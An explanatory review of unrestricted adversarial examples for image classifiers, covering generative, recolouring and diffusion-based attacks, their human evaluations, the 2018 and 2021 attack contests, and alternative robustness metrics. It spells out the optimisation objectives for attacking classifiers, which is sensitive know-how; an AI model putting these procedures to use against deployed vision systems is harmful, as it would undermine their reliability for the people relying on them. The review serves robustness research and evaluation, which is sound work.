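Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, created adversarial examples without starting from an original image. They gave the example of an attacker who makes a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an existing one. The new sign's font and size may differ from those of any real sign, as long as people still recognise it as a stop sign.

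Let 𝒪 be the set of images that look legitimate to people, o(x) the label that people give to image x, and f(x) the model's label. The set of unrestricted adversarial examples is

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

The corresponding definition for norm-bounded attacks adds several conditions. There must be an image x′ in the test set 𝒯 that the model classifies correctly, that has the same human label as x, and that lies within ε of it:

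$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : \exists x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Every member of 𝒜_p is therefore also in 𝒜_u. Every ordinary test error is too, so the test set attack already produces unrestricted adversarial examples. In early drafts, Song and colleagues called their images generative adversarial examples. Brown, Carlini and colleagues adopted the term "unrestricted" at about the same time for their contest, in which human judges also decide the labels.

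A norm-bounded attacker can copy the label from the nearby image x′, but an image generated from scratch has no such source for its label. Song and colleagues therefore used a generator g(z, y) that produces an image from a latent code z and an intended class y, such as "4". During the generator's training, an auxiliary classifier c is trained to predict the class of real and generated images, and the generator's loss falls when c predicts the intended class. If the generator were perfect, an attacker would only have to find a code and a class for which f(g(z, y)) ≠ y.

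### The search for a misclassified image

The attacker chooses a source class y_s, which people should see, and a target class y_t, which the model should report. The search starts from a random code z⁰ of m numbers and uses gradients to find a code z that minimises

$$-\log f(y_t \mid x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\,(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_m) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(y_s \mid x).$$

Here x is the generated image g(z, y_s), and h_i = max(0, |z_i − z_i⁰| − ϵ). The first term falls as the model puts more probability on the target class. The sum keeps the latent code near its random starting point. Each of the code's m numbers can move by up to ϵ without adding to the loss, and further movement is penalised in proportion rather than forbidden. Without this term, searches for the same class might all end at the same image. The limit applies to the latent code, so the pixels can change by any amount.

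The last term falls as the auxiliary classifier, c, becomes more confident that the image shows the source class. Song and colleagues hoped that an image that fooled the attacked model would not usually fool c. However, they set λ₂, the weight on this term, to zero in every MNIST attack, so only the generator and the closeness to z⁰ kept those images in their intended class.

An optional extra adds a little noise to the generated image:

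$$g(z,\tau,y) = g(z,y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}}\tanh(\tau).$$

The search adjusts z together with τ, which has one entry per pixel. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, τ changes each pixel by at most ϵ_attack, so the method adds a norm-bounded attack to a synthetic image. Song and colleagues pointed out that if the "generator" only returns stored test images, the method is close to the fast gradient sign method or projected gradient descent.

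If a search fails, the algorithm draws a new random code and starts again, until it has an image that fools the model.

### Results against defended models

The experiments used MNIST, photographs of house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), and photographs of celebrities (CelebA), which the models classified as female or male. Song and colleagues chose these tasks because online workers can label the images with little ambiguity. They trained their generators on all available images, including the test sets, because they assumed that attackers can collect plenty of data.

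Five workers labelled each generated image and could answer "N/A" if it looked illegitimate or belonged to no class. The majority vote counted as the true label. On real MNIST digits, the majority vote matched the official labels 99.6% of the time.

| Attacked model | Success of norm-bounded attacks | Success of generated images | Success with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
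| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |
| MNIST, certified by Raghunathan and colleagues | at most 35.0% | 86.6% | not tested |
| MNIST, certified by Kolter and Wong | at most 5.8% | 88.8% | not tested |

The success rate of a norm-bounded attack is the share of existing images that a small change can turn into errors. For generated images, the algorithm discarded every search that failed to fool the model, and the success rate is the share of the remaining images that people assigned to the source class. An 85% success rate therefore means that people saw the intended digit in 85% of the images that fooled the model, not that the model misclassifies 85% of generated digits. An attacker who can generate images at will may not mind the failed searches, but these rates can't replace robust accuracy.

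People could often tell that the images were synthetic. When Song and colleagues paired a real digit with an image generated to fool one of the two certified models, people picked out the synthetic one 76.8% or 78.2% of the time, depending on the model. For comparison, the researchers let projected gradient descent change each pixel by up to 0.31 or 0.2, enough to fool the models about as often. People picked out those images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time. An attacker who must avoid suspicion would prefer the generated digits, although people still spotted them far more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

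The images were less effective against models other than the one attacked. Song and colleagues took the digits that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST model, kept those with confirmed labels, and tested them on other classifiers. An undefended network with the same architecture classified 95.1% of them correctly, and the two certified models classified 77.1% and 84.3% correctly. With added noise, accuracy was 78.3% for the undefended network and 78.1% and 63.0% for the certified ones. Most of the errors on noise-free digits were therefore specific to the attacked model, which makes these digits less useful to an attacker who can't inspect the target.

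### Why the certificates still hold

A certificate for an MNIST digit x′ at ε = 0.1 is a proof that

$$f(x'+\delta) = o(x') \quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.1.$$

Kolter and Wong's method proved that, for 94.2% of the digits tested, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could not make the model misclassify the digit, so attacks within this limit could succeed on at most 5.8%. Each proof covers only a small region around one existing digit. A newly generated 4 with a different slant or thickness will usually differ from every existing digit by more than 0.1 at some pixel, so it falls outside all these regions. An image that people see as a 4 and the model classifies as a 9 would refute a proof only if every pixel were within 0.1 of the corresponding pixel in a certified 4.

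There could even be a guarantee that the model gives the same wrong answer throughout the region around a misread digit. Song and colleagues said they had not broken the defences, because they had considered a different threat model. However, the proof does not show that the model is safe on 94.2% of all legible digits.

### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The main objection to these attacks is that the generator may produce an image of the wrong class. If it produces a 9 when given the label 4, a classifier that outputs "9" is correct, but the search counts the image as a successful attack until a person checks it.

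Selecting images on which the model disagrees with the requested class makes this problem worse. Suppose that a share g of generated images misses its class, that the model disagrees with the requested class on all of these, and that it misreads a share e of the rest. If the attacker samples images at random and keeps the disagreements, the share for which the generator is to blame is

$$\frac{g}{g+(1-g)\,e}.$$

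If the generator's error rate g and the model's error rate e are both 1%, the generator causes about half the disagreements. If e falls to 0.1% while g stays the same, the generator causes about 91% of them. A generator with a low average error rate can therefore still be a poor source of adversarial examples against an accurate model. Song and colleagues' directed search partly avoids this problem because it looks for images the model misclassifies instead of relying on errors that occur by chance.

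Song and colleagues argued that the classifier is usually at fault, rather than the generator. For random linear functions with independent, bounded weights, they proved a limit on how much a small change to every input can move the average output. The limit is lower for functions with few inputs and many outputs. By this reasoning, a generator, which turns a fairly short code into many pixels, should be more stable than a classifier, which turns many pixels into a few scores. Song and colleagues described the assumptions as strong, and trained networks are neither linear nor random.

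The digit 1 is a clear exception in their own results. When the search had to fool the certified models with a 1, people agreed that the image showed a 1 in only 48.3% of cases for one model and 57.3% for the other. Agreement was above 80% for every other digit. The majority vote also hides some disagreement, because all five workers chose the same label for only about half of the images.

Later papers confirm that people have to check the labels. *AT-GAN* (2019) objected that an auxiliary classifier can't guarantee that an image looks realistic to a person. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) counted an attack as successful only if people saw the requested class, which they did for 80% of images on average when any wrong answer from the classifier was enough. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020),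 judges checked about 192 generated images per test before any attack had altered them, and rejected about 53 (28%) for not matching the requested class. The paper required the class to be clear but didn't require the image to be photorealistic. By that standard, Song and colleagues' digits aren't defective just because people could tell they were synthetic.

Better generators produce far fewer images that don't match their intended class. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) used StyleGAN, a more advanced GAN with separate controls for overall style and fine detail, to make 4,800 adversarial images of scenes and objects. Majority votes by three workers matched the intended class for 99.7% of the images with altered detail and 98.7% of those with altered style. A few of the style changes made the image unrecognisable.

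### Colour and texture in larger photographs

GANs were hard to train on collections as varied as ImageNet, so Bhattad, Chong and colleagues went back to editing existing photographs in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019). Their colour attack converts a photograph to greyscale and gives it to a network trained to colour such images. The network also accepts hints, small patches of colour at chosen places. The attacker adjusts the hints and their positions by gradient descent until the classifier gives the recoloured photograph the target label.

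To keep the colours plausible, the attack takes 50 initial hints from parts of the original whose colour is predictable. A road is nearly always grey, while an umbrella could be almost any colour. When Bhattad and colleagues let the attack change the colouring network, with no hints, the results looked unrealistic but showed what the classifier relied on. In one photograph, the road turned from grey to blue, and the classifier labelled the clearly visible car as a tench, a kind of fish.

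The texture attack transfers some texture to the original image from a similar photograph of the target class. The correlations between features at neighbouring layers of a network represent texture, and the attack changes the original to bring its correlations closer to the photograph's. The loss also includes a small term for the target label. Stopping after a few steps keeps the image from looking like a painting.

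Both attacks produced the chosen wrong label on ResNet-50 at least 98% of the time. Bhattad and colleagues also tried Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift, which produced the chosen label only 1.2% of the time. It had reached 35.4% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of 1,000. An attacker can adjust only two numbers in the colour shift, which gives little control over which wrong label the model returns.

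Large, smooth colour changes survived JPEG compression better than fine noise did. After compression, 38% to 52% of the recoloured images still fooled the network, compared with 12% to 13% for two norm-based attacks. Recoloured and retextured images also transferred better to an adversarially trained network that had not been the target, although most failed to fool it. That network misclassified 10% to 19% of the recoloured images and 2% to 7% of the retextured ones, compared with 1.4% for the norm-based attacks.

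Bhattad and colleagues tested whether the images looked realistic and did not ask people to label them. Each of 598 workers saw pairs of original and altered photographs for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered photograph in up to 47.6% of trials for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020), in *D2B*, found that people easily recognised images from this kind of attack when it succeeded 80% of the time. They proposed an alternative that again bounds the attack, but by how far the activations inside a network move rather than by pixel distance.

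Several other groups refined the colour attack. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) traces this work back to Hosseini and Poovendran and describes a method that recolours each region of a photograph using a library of realistic colours.

### Attacks with diffusion models

Most recent attacks that generate images use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. Attackers moved from GANs to diffusion models because diffusion models produce better images, according to *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which extends these attacks from photographs to the distance images produced by laser scanners.

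Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, add the attack to each step. The diffusion model first produces a slightly cleaner image x̄ of the requested class y. The attacker then moves it in the direction that makes the target label more probable to the attacked model:

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla_{\bar{x}_{t-1}} \log p_f(y_{\text{target}} \mid \bar{x}_{t-1}).$$

Here, s sets the strength of the attack, and σ_t is the amount of random noise at step t. The remaining steps remove changes that look like noise and tend to keep those that fit a natural picture. The attacker can also blend in the most important region of a reference photograph so that the result resembles that photograph.

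On ImageNet, ScoreAdv fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 with 97.6% of its images. The same images fooled nine other models 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for Natural Color Fool, 32.3% for Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack and 23.8% for projected gradient descent.

Huang and Tang count an attack as successful when the attacked model assigns an image generated for class y to the target class. They assume that the image's true label is y because that is the class the generator was asked for. Song and colleagues had used human votes to test this assumption. Diffusion models follow such requests much better than the GANs of 2018 did, but the attack pushes the image towards another class at every step.

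Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, found that an image made with this kind of guidance often differs only imperceptibly from the one the model would have made without it. The attack then amounts to a small perturbation of a synthetic picture, even though no norm limits it. To get larger changes, they average the gradient over transformed copies of the image, which weakens the effect of fine noise, and steer generation towards images that combine features of both classes.

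The researchers wanted images that resemble ordinary test errors, such as a shark on sand that a model misclassifies because it has learned to associate sharks with water. By their measurements, these images were closer to real test errors than those from the attacks they improved on, and other models misclassified them more often. But an image that combines features of two classes may not have a clear label, so human checks matter even more for this method than for the earlier attacks.

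Fazlija and colleagues tested three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on the same adversarially trained ResNet-50. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example is narrower than Song and colleagues', because it requires a starting image and an alteration that people don't notice. People rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

| Attack | Success against the model | Average rating, altered images | Average rating, real images |
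|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

Natural Color Fool succeeded about as often here as against the ordinary ResNet-50 in Huang and Tang's tests (91.4%), so adversarial training against small changes seems to have given no protection from it. It was also the easiest attack to notice. AdvPP was the hardest to notice and made people less confident about the real photographs mixed in with the altered ones, but it rarely fooled the model. Some earlier claims of realism may have relied on undefended models, which an attacker can fool with gentler changes.

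The ratings measure whether an image looks altered, not whether it has kept its label. ACA produces almost entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the original and often show the main object abstractly, so their labels would be worth checking separately. For some uses, the label doesn't matter. For example, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies diffusion-based changes to personal photographs so that AI models can't identify where they were taken.

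Several standard image-quality measures combined ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found its images the least convincing. GPT-4o could rate a full set of 2,966 images for about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with 50 people, but it flagged only 29% of the AdvPP images.

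## The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge

If attackers may submit any image, someone has to judge what each image shows. In September 2018, Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain and Paul Christiano of OpenAI proposed a public contest that would employ people to judge the images and offer prizes to attackers and defenders. They wanted classifiers that never make a confident mistake, which would help against accidents as well as attacks. For example, a home assistant that is confidently wrong about whom a message is for may send something private to a stranger instead of checking with its owner.

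Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which a defence would lose as soon as it made one confident mistake. Attackers would see the defence before choosing an image, and the contest would have no closing date, so the two sides could keep responding to each other. Earlier contests tolerated errors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes one in which the organisers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence and scored the defences by how many images they classified correctly.

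### Birds, bicycles and abstentions

A defender's model receives an image and outputs "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Brown and colleagues chose this task because people can reliably label almost any image as a bird, a bicycle or neither, and existing models could already reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test photographs. They also wanted a task that nobody could solve with hand-written rules. Otherwise, they would have had to require machine learning, and they expected the best entries to barely meet whatever definition of it they chose.

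The photographs came from Open Images, a public collection. Several people labelled each one, and the organisers kept it only if everyone agreed that it obviously showed a bird or obviously showed a bicycle. The organisers wanted to make the contest as easy as possible for defenders, so they ruled out ambiguous images, such as a bird riding a bicycle, and images that show neither object clearly, such as an aerial view of a park (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*).

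A model that always abstained would never make a mistake, so the rules also required useful answers on a private set of clean photographs, the eligibility set. Brown and colleagues worded this requirement in three ways. In one place a model must reach 80% accuracy on the set, in another it may abstain on at most 20% of it, and in a third it must "obtain perfect accuracy on 80%" of it. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 photographs and gets 50 wrong is 85% accurate on the full set and abstains on 10%, so it passes the first two versions. It passes the third only if its errors fall outside the 800 photographs that count. The published scores are accuracies at 80% coverage, which fits the third version best.

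Outside the eligibility set, a model could abstain as often as it liked, by any mechanism.

### From submission to verdict

An attacker might photograph a heron and find that one of the defences labels it "bicycle". The attacker can discover this independently, because the organisers publish each defence's trained model and the code for training and running it. Besides taking photographs, Brown and Olsson invited attackers to use 3D rendering, image-editing software and generative models.

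Each attacking team may upload ten images a day if its email address is associated with a paper on the preprint server arXiv or the review board has approved the team. Just before midnight each Friday, the organisers collect the week's images, publish them all and send them to at least three human judges.

The judges first say whether a bird, or any depiction of one, appears anywhere in the image, and then answer the same question about bicycles. They may answer "definitely" only if they are confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. The image qualifies only if every judge answers "definitely yes" for the bird and "definitely no" for the bicycle, so a toy bicycle in the background would disqualify it. Each judge then outlines the largest bird and confirms that it is complete, unobstructed, and either a real, live bird or a photorealistic rendering of one. The bird must take up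 at least half of the image.

If any judge is unsure, the organisers reject the image. If all the judges agree that the image shows a heron, the defence has made a confident mistake and is eliminated. The defence's makers can appeal to a review board of researchers who helped organise the contest, and the board can ask more judges or decide itself. An attacker can appeal against a rejection only in exceptional cases, since uploading a similar image is usually easier.

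### Stakes and prizes

Brown and colleagues split the prize money equally between defenders and attackers but had not yet fixed the total. A defence could compete for the defenders' half only if it was "staked", meaning that someone had put up a small reward for breaking it. The review board would stake the most promising defences every few weeks. A team could also stake its own defence, and would get its money back if nobody broke it.

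The first staked defence to survive for 90 days would win the defenders' half, shared with any other survivors from the same batch. Before paying, the review board would re-examine every image attackers had submitted, including those the judges had rejected. Attackers who broke a defence in the same week would split its reward. New defences had to withstand every successful image from earlier rounds, so nobody could win by resubmitting a model with a known weakness.

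AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* (2018) instead had a fixed schedule, with submissions from June to November and plans to replace the five models under attack every two weeks.

It is hard to say whether 90 days is long enough. Adversarial logit pairing went unbroken for about four months before researchers published the attack that reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. But that attack stayed inside the norm ball, while the contest's attackers could have tried rotations or ordinary photographs on the first day. A reward might also have led researchers to find the attack sooner. However, a defence could survive because few people tried to break it, and the proposed rewards for attackers were small.

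### Ambiguous images and single errors

The rules for judges exclude many images that matter in practice. A photograph of someone riding a bicycle would not qualify, because the rider's legs hide part of the frame. A self-driving car has to recognise cyclists, who are often partly hidden behind other vehicles, so even a winning defence might be unsafe on a road.

Strict judging is necessary because a single wrong verdict can eliminate a good defence. Suppose an attacker uploads ambiguous images, and each judge has a 10% chance of wrongly giving all the required answers. If the judges err independently, three of them will all approve about one such image in 1,000. An attacker who uploads ten images a day for 90 days then has about a 59% chance of getting at least one approved. Using five judges would reduce the chance to about 1% but raise the cost of judging by two thirds. In practice, judges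 tend to be confused by the same images, so adding judges would help less, and the organisers would still need an appeals process.

Judging would have been a continuing expense. If 100 teams each uploaded as many images as the daily limit allowed, the organisers would need at least 3,000 completed questionnaires a day to judge them. The limit controls this cost without restricting the search much, because attackers can test millions of images on their own computers and upload only those that fool the model.

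Such a search makes the single-error standard very demanding. If a model makes confident errors on a fraction e of ordinary bird and bicycle photographs, and attackers try N of them, the model survives with probability

$$P_{\text{survive}} = (1-e)^N.$$

The rules allowed a defence up to a minute per image on a particular graphics processor. At that speed, an attacker with one processor could test 129,600 photographs in 90 days, and the model would need an error rate below about one in 187,000 to have an even chance of surviving. A faster model would need a lower error rate, because attackers could test more photographs in the same time. Defenders therefore had some reason to make their models slow. They could do this much less in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), which set a limit of 40 milliseconds per image on an older processor.

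The standard also treats a model with one rare error the same as a model with thousands of errors, although the first may be a great improvement. Brown and colleagues considered giving smaller prizes to defences that survived less than 90 days, which would have recorded some of this progress.

Abstention may make the standard too easy to meet. A model could learn what Open Images photographs look like and abstain on anything unusual, including every rendering, collage and rotated picture. Brown and colleagues explicitly accepted abstaining on all adversarial inputs. They kept the eligibility set private and reserved the right to run further tests, so that a defender couldn't simply memorise the photographs that required an answer. Attackers could still use ordinary photographs against a cautious model, which would fail the eligibility test if it abstained too often on such photographs.

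Whether abstaining is a good outcome depends on the application. A home assistant can ask its owner to repeat a name, but a car that abstains on the object ahead still has to act. AIcrowd's rules, by contrast, counted an attack as successful whenever a model failed to classify a legitimate input.

### How few images lie near a test image

Brown and colleagues also estimated how small a part of all possible images the norm-bounded threat model covers. They considered images of 229 by 229 pixels, or 52,441 pixels in all, with 256 possible values for each pixel. An L∞ limit of 16 steps lets each pixel take about 32 values. If the norm balls around the 40,152 test images of the 2014 ImageNet contest don't overlap, the share of images inside them is

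$$\frac{40{,}152\times 32^{52{,}441}}{256^{52{,}441}} = 40{,}152\times\Big(\frac{1}{8}\Big)^{52{,}441} \approx 10^{-47{,}354}.$$

The paper prints the result as 10^−4,494, but its formula gives about 10^−47,354. The base-10 logarithm of 8 is about 0.90309, and 52,441 times that is about 47,359. Multiplying by the number of test images reduces the size of the exponent by only about 5.

The formula is also slightly off. A value that can move up to 16 steps in either direction, or stay the same, has 33 options instead of 32, and a colour image has three values per pixel. Correcting both errors makes the share about 10^−139,970. Brown and colleagues concluded only that the share is vanishingly small, which remains true.

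That conclusion has little bearing on attacks, though, because almost every image counted is meaningless static that the contest's judges would reject. A defender would want to know what share of recognisable photographs lies near a test image, and nobody can work that out by counting pixel values. The proportion of all possible images allowed would also be tiny under almost any limit. Barring just one of the 256 values at each pixel would leave only about one image in 10^89.

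The number of images available to an attacker also does not show how dangerous the attack is. The grid of rotations and shifts from 2017 contains only 775 versions of each image, compared with 32^52,441 in the norm ball, yet it defeated networks that adversarial training had made robust inside the ball. Successful attacks of this kind are much better evidence for dropping the norm limit than the number of possible images is.

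### The warm-up

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted defences to beat three fixed attacks. The project's GitHub page lists 1,000 images made with the SPSA attack, 1,000 made by rotating and shifting photographs, and 100 made with the boundary attack.

SPSA stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. It searches an L∞ ball without access to the model's gradients, which it estimates from the outputs. The attacker picks a random pattern Δ in which every entry is +1 or −1, adds a little of it to the image, subtracts the same amount from the original, and compares the losses L:

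$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+c\Delta)-L(x-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta.$$

Here c is a small step size. A single estimate is very rough, but the average over many random patterns approximates the true gradient. The attacker can then move the image in the direction that raises the loss.

The boundary attack needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from an image the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original photograph, so that the final image is a small L2 distance from the original.

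Brown and colleagues showed that a worthless defence could stop both attacks. Their program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the input, runs an ordinary network, and returns exactly 1 for the winning class and 0 for the other. The noise keeps shifting the boundary slightly, so the boundary attack can't follow it. The rounded outputs rarely change when SPSA makes a small step, so the estimated gradient is nearly always zero. Neither the noise nor the rounding removes the network's errors near the photograph. The rotation attack still works because it tries every position on a grid and needs neither a gradient nor a stable boundary.

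AIcrowd's contest required models to give the same answer each time they saw the same input, which would have excluded the noise. Brown and colleagues instead used the example to explain why the warm-up couldn't replace a contest in which attackers respond to each defence.

The warm-up scoreboard for birds and bicycles gives accuracy at 80% coverage:

| Model | Date | Clean | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
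|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on bird and bicycle images | October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (Zhang and Li) | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (Qin and Uesato) | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two ResNets were Google Brain's own baselines. The ImageNet model performed well against rotations but failed almost completely against norm-bounded attacks, even though it only had to tell birds from bicycles. In a simpler version of the warm-up, with two classes of MNIST digits, a network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues showed the opposite pattern, scoring 19.6% against SPSA and 0% against rotations and shifts. An early copy of the scoreboard, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, lists the 19.6% under the undefended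 network. The later version is more plausible, because only the network using Mądry's method had been trained against L∞ attacks.

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the entry that scored 100% on every test, including an additional one with common image corruptions. Uesato had co-written the paper from which the organisers took the SPSA attack. The entry's name suggests that it used local linearity regularisation, a training method from *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Linearization* (Qin et al., 2019). The method penalises sharp curvature in the network's loss near the training images. When the loss is close to linear, its gradient points reliably towards the worst small change, so training needs fewer attack steps and misleading gradients can't conceal the network's errors.

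On the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, the method reached 47% accuracy against a strong white-box attack with an L∞ limit of 4/255. The perfect warm-up score came from a much easier test, which had two very different classes, left out a fifth of the images, and included no attacker who could study the finished model. The boundary test was also small, with 100 images, so a model that failed on 2% of such images would pass at least 13% of the time.

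### What became of the contest

The contest was due to begin once someone had conclusively solved the warm-up. After Qin and Uesato submitted an entry, the organisers wrote on GitHub that they were verifying it with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. That notice is still the latest update on the page. No record has surfaced of the contest opening, a staked defence or a prize.

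The project changed owners. Levine (2019), in *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research*, announced that Olsson had joined the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in January 2019. The entry for *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples* in Good First Issue, a directory of open-source projects, lists Open Philanthropy as the code's owner and dates the last change to 17 September 2020. The organisers gave no public reason for the silence. Judging costs and the departure of an organiser may each have contributed, but there is no evidence on record favouring either explanation.

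The warm-up scores are therefore the contest's only results, and they all come from fixed attacks that Brown and colleagues had designed as a preliminary. The contest never publicly tested the proposal's main question, whether any defence could survive 90 days of unrestricted attack.

### The 2021 contest on ImageNet

A later contest, with quite different rules, did get as far as human judging. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes the contest, which Alibaba organised with researchers at Tsinghua University. About 100 teams made 3,007 submissions, competing only as attackers against models the organisers had chosen.

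Every attack had to start from a given photograph. The organisers picked 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target models classified correctly, and used 5,000 in each of three stages. They scored the first two stages automatically, multiplying an attack's success rate by two measures of image quality. One compared the altered images as a group with the clean ones, and the other was based on LPIPS, the learned perceptual distance, between each altered image and its original. Chen and colleagues added LPIPS to stop contestants from submitting pictures found online, which would often have fooled the models and which the 2018 contest's rules would have allowed.

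In the final stage, five people compared each successful image x̂ with its original. They voted on whether its meaning had survived and rated its visual quality. A team's score was

$$\sum_{\hat x\,:\,f(\hat x)\neq y} S_s(\hat x)\,\frac{S_q(\hat x)}{5},$$

where S_s is 1 if the majority thought the meaning had survived and 0 otherwise, and S_q is the average quality rating, at most 5. The highest possible score was therefore 5,000. (The published scale lists 1 as the best quality, but the formula rewards high ratings, so the organisers presumably reversed it.) This took up to 25,000 votes on meaning and as many quality ratings for each finalist.

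| Place | Team | How it changed the image | Success in stage two | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AdvRandom | L∞ noise, with a limit chosen for each image | 82.8% | 2,210 |
| 2 | GoodAdv | Mostly changes to fine detail | 76.0% | 2,114 |
| 3 | DemiguiseWoo | Noise, with a penalty for perceptible differences | 76.6% | 1,861 |
| 4 | Advers | L∞ noise of up to 32/255 | 80.0% | 1,816 |
| 5 | fangzheng00 | L∞ noise of up to 16/255 | 80.0% | 1,805 |

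Three of the top five teams, including the winner, used norm-bounded noise in a contest for unrestricted attacks. Advers had tried many methods in the first stage and settled on L∞ noise because it earned a higher machine score. The rules encouraged this choice by fixing the starting point and rewarding closeness to it, so a team that recoloured a photograph or generated a new one would lose points even if everyone could still recognise the object. In Gilmer and colleagues' terms, this was a contest in content-preserving perturbations with an extra reward for subtle ones. The ranking does not show that small noise is the best attack for someone free to submit anything.

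AdvRandom won by making the noise no stronger than necessary. The team didn't know the final target models, so it split its own networks into two groups. It computed noise on one group with a limit of 4/255, then raised the limit in steps, to at most 64/255, until the other group gave the correct label a probability below 1%. Advers used a limit of 32/255 for every image and fooled the targets with 95.5% of the final images, but its score works out to only about 1.9 points out of 5 per successful image. AdvRandom averaged 2.85 points, which implies it succeeded on only about 78% of the images. Hongyang Zhang, one of AdvRandom's three members, had come close to solving the 2018 warm-up with TRADESv2.

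Open-ended attack contests have since moved to language models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, describes a contest with a $500,000 prize pool for finding flaws in two models whose weights anyone could download. As in the 2018 contest, attackers had full access and no norm limit, but they had to find previously unidentified vulnerabilities, whereas a familiar kind of error would have been enough to break a defence in 2018.

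## Defences and tests that go beyond a single norm bound

Without human judges, defenders need scores that a computer can produce. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues called for proxy metrics, which are computable approximations of the limits on particular kinds of attacker.

### Proxy metrics and held-out transformations

Changes to an image range from ones nobody can see to ones that destroy its content. Gilmer and colleagues wanted a way to generate attacks at any point in this range, so that defenders could test at the point that matches their own system. Some of the best measures of how similar two images are in content come from deep networks, but Gilmer and colleagues saw a problem with using these measures to test how robust such networks are.

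As a more practical step, they suggested testing models on held-out transformations. A researcher lists families of changes that preserve content, such as rotations or lines drawn across a digit, then trains a model on some families and tests it on the others. Testing on the training families would show little, because networks can learn specific distortions very well. Networks trained on distorted CAPTCHA text, for example, learned to read it better than people do.

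Many earlier evaluations had gone wrong when searching for the worst possible input. Measuring errors on held-out transformations doesn't require that search, so Gilmer and colleagues thought it was more reliable. They still considered it limited, because an intelligent attacker can find errors that random changes miss.

They doubted that a general metric would help against attackers who create inputs from scratch, and recommended starting with one concrete threat. They praised a spam filter by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley that was designed to catch spammers who deliberately misspell telltale words. Some defences don't involve the classifier at all, such as a voice assistant that notifies its owner whenever it receives a command.

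### Distances that account for where pixels move

An Lp norm compares each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, replaced it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness has to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. After scaling each image so that its brightness adds up to 1, the distance is

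$$W(x,x')=\min_{\Pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_j\Pi_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i\Pi_{ij}=x'_j.$$

Here Π_ij is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the distance between those pixels. Shifting black and white stripes by one pixel produces the largest possible Lp distances, but all the brightness moves only one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is 1.

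The attack is a version of projected gradient descent. After each step, it must return the image to the Wasserstein ball, which is itself a hard optimisation problem. Wong and colleagues solved it approximately and let brightness move only to nearby pixels. Within a radius of 0.1, which lets 10% of the brightness move by one pixel, their attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%, and adversarial training raised it to 76%. The shifted stripes are at ten times that radius, so the ball still excludes some changes that people would hardly notice.

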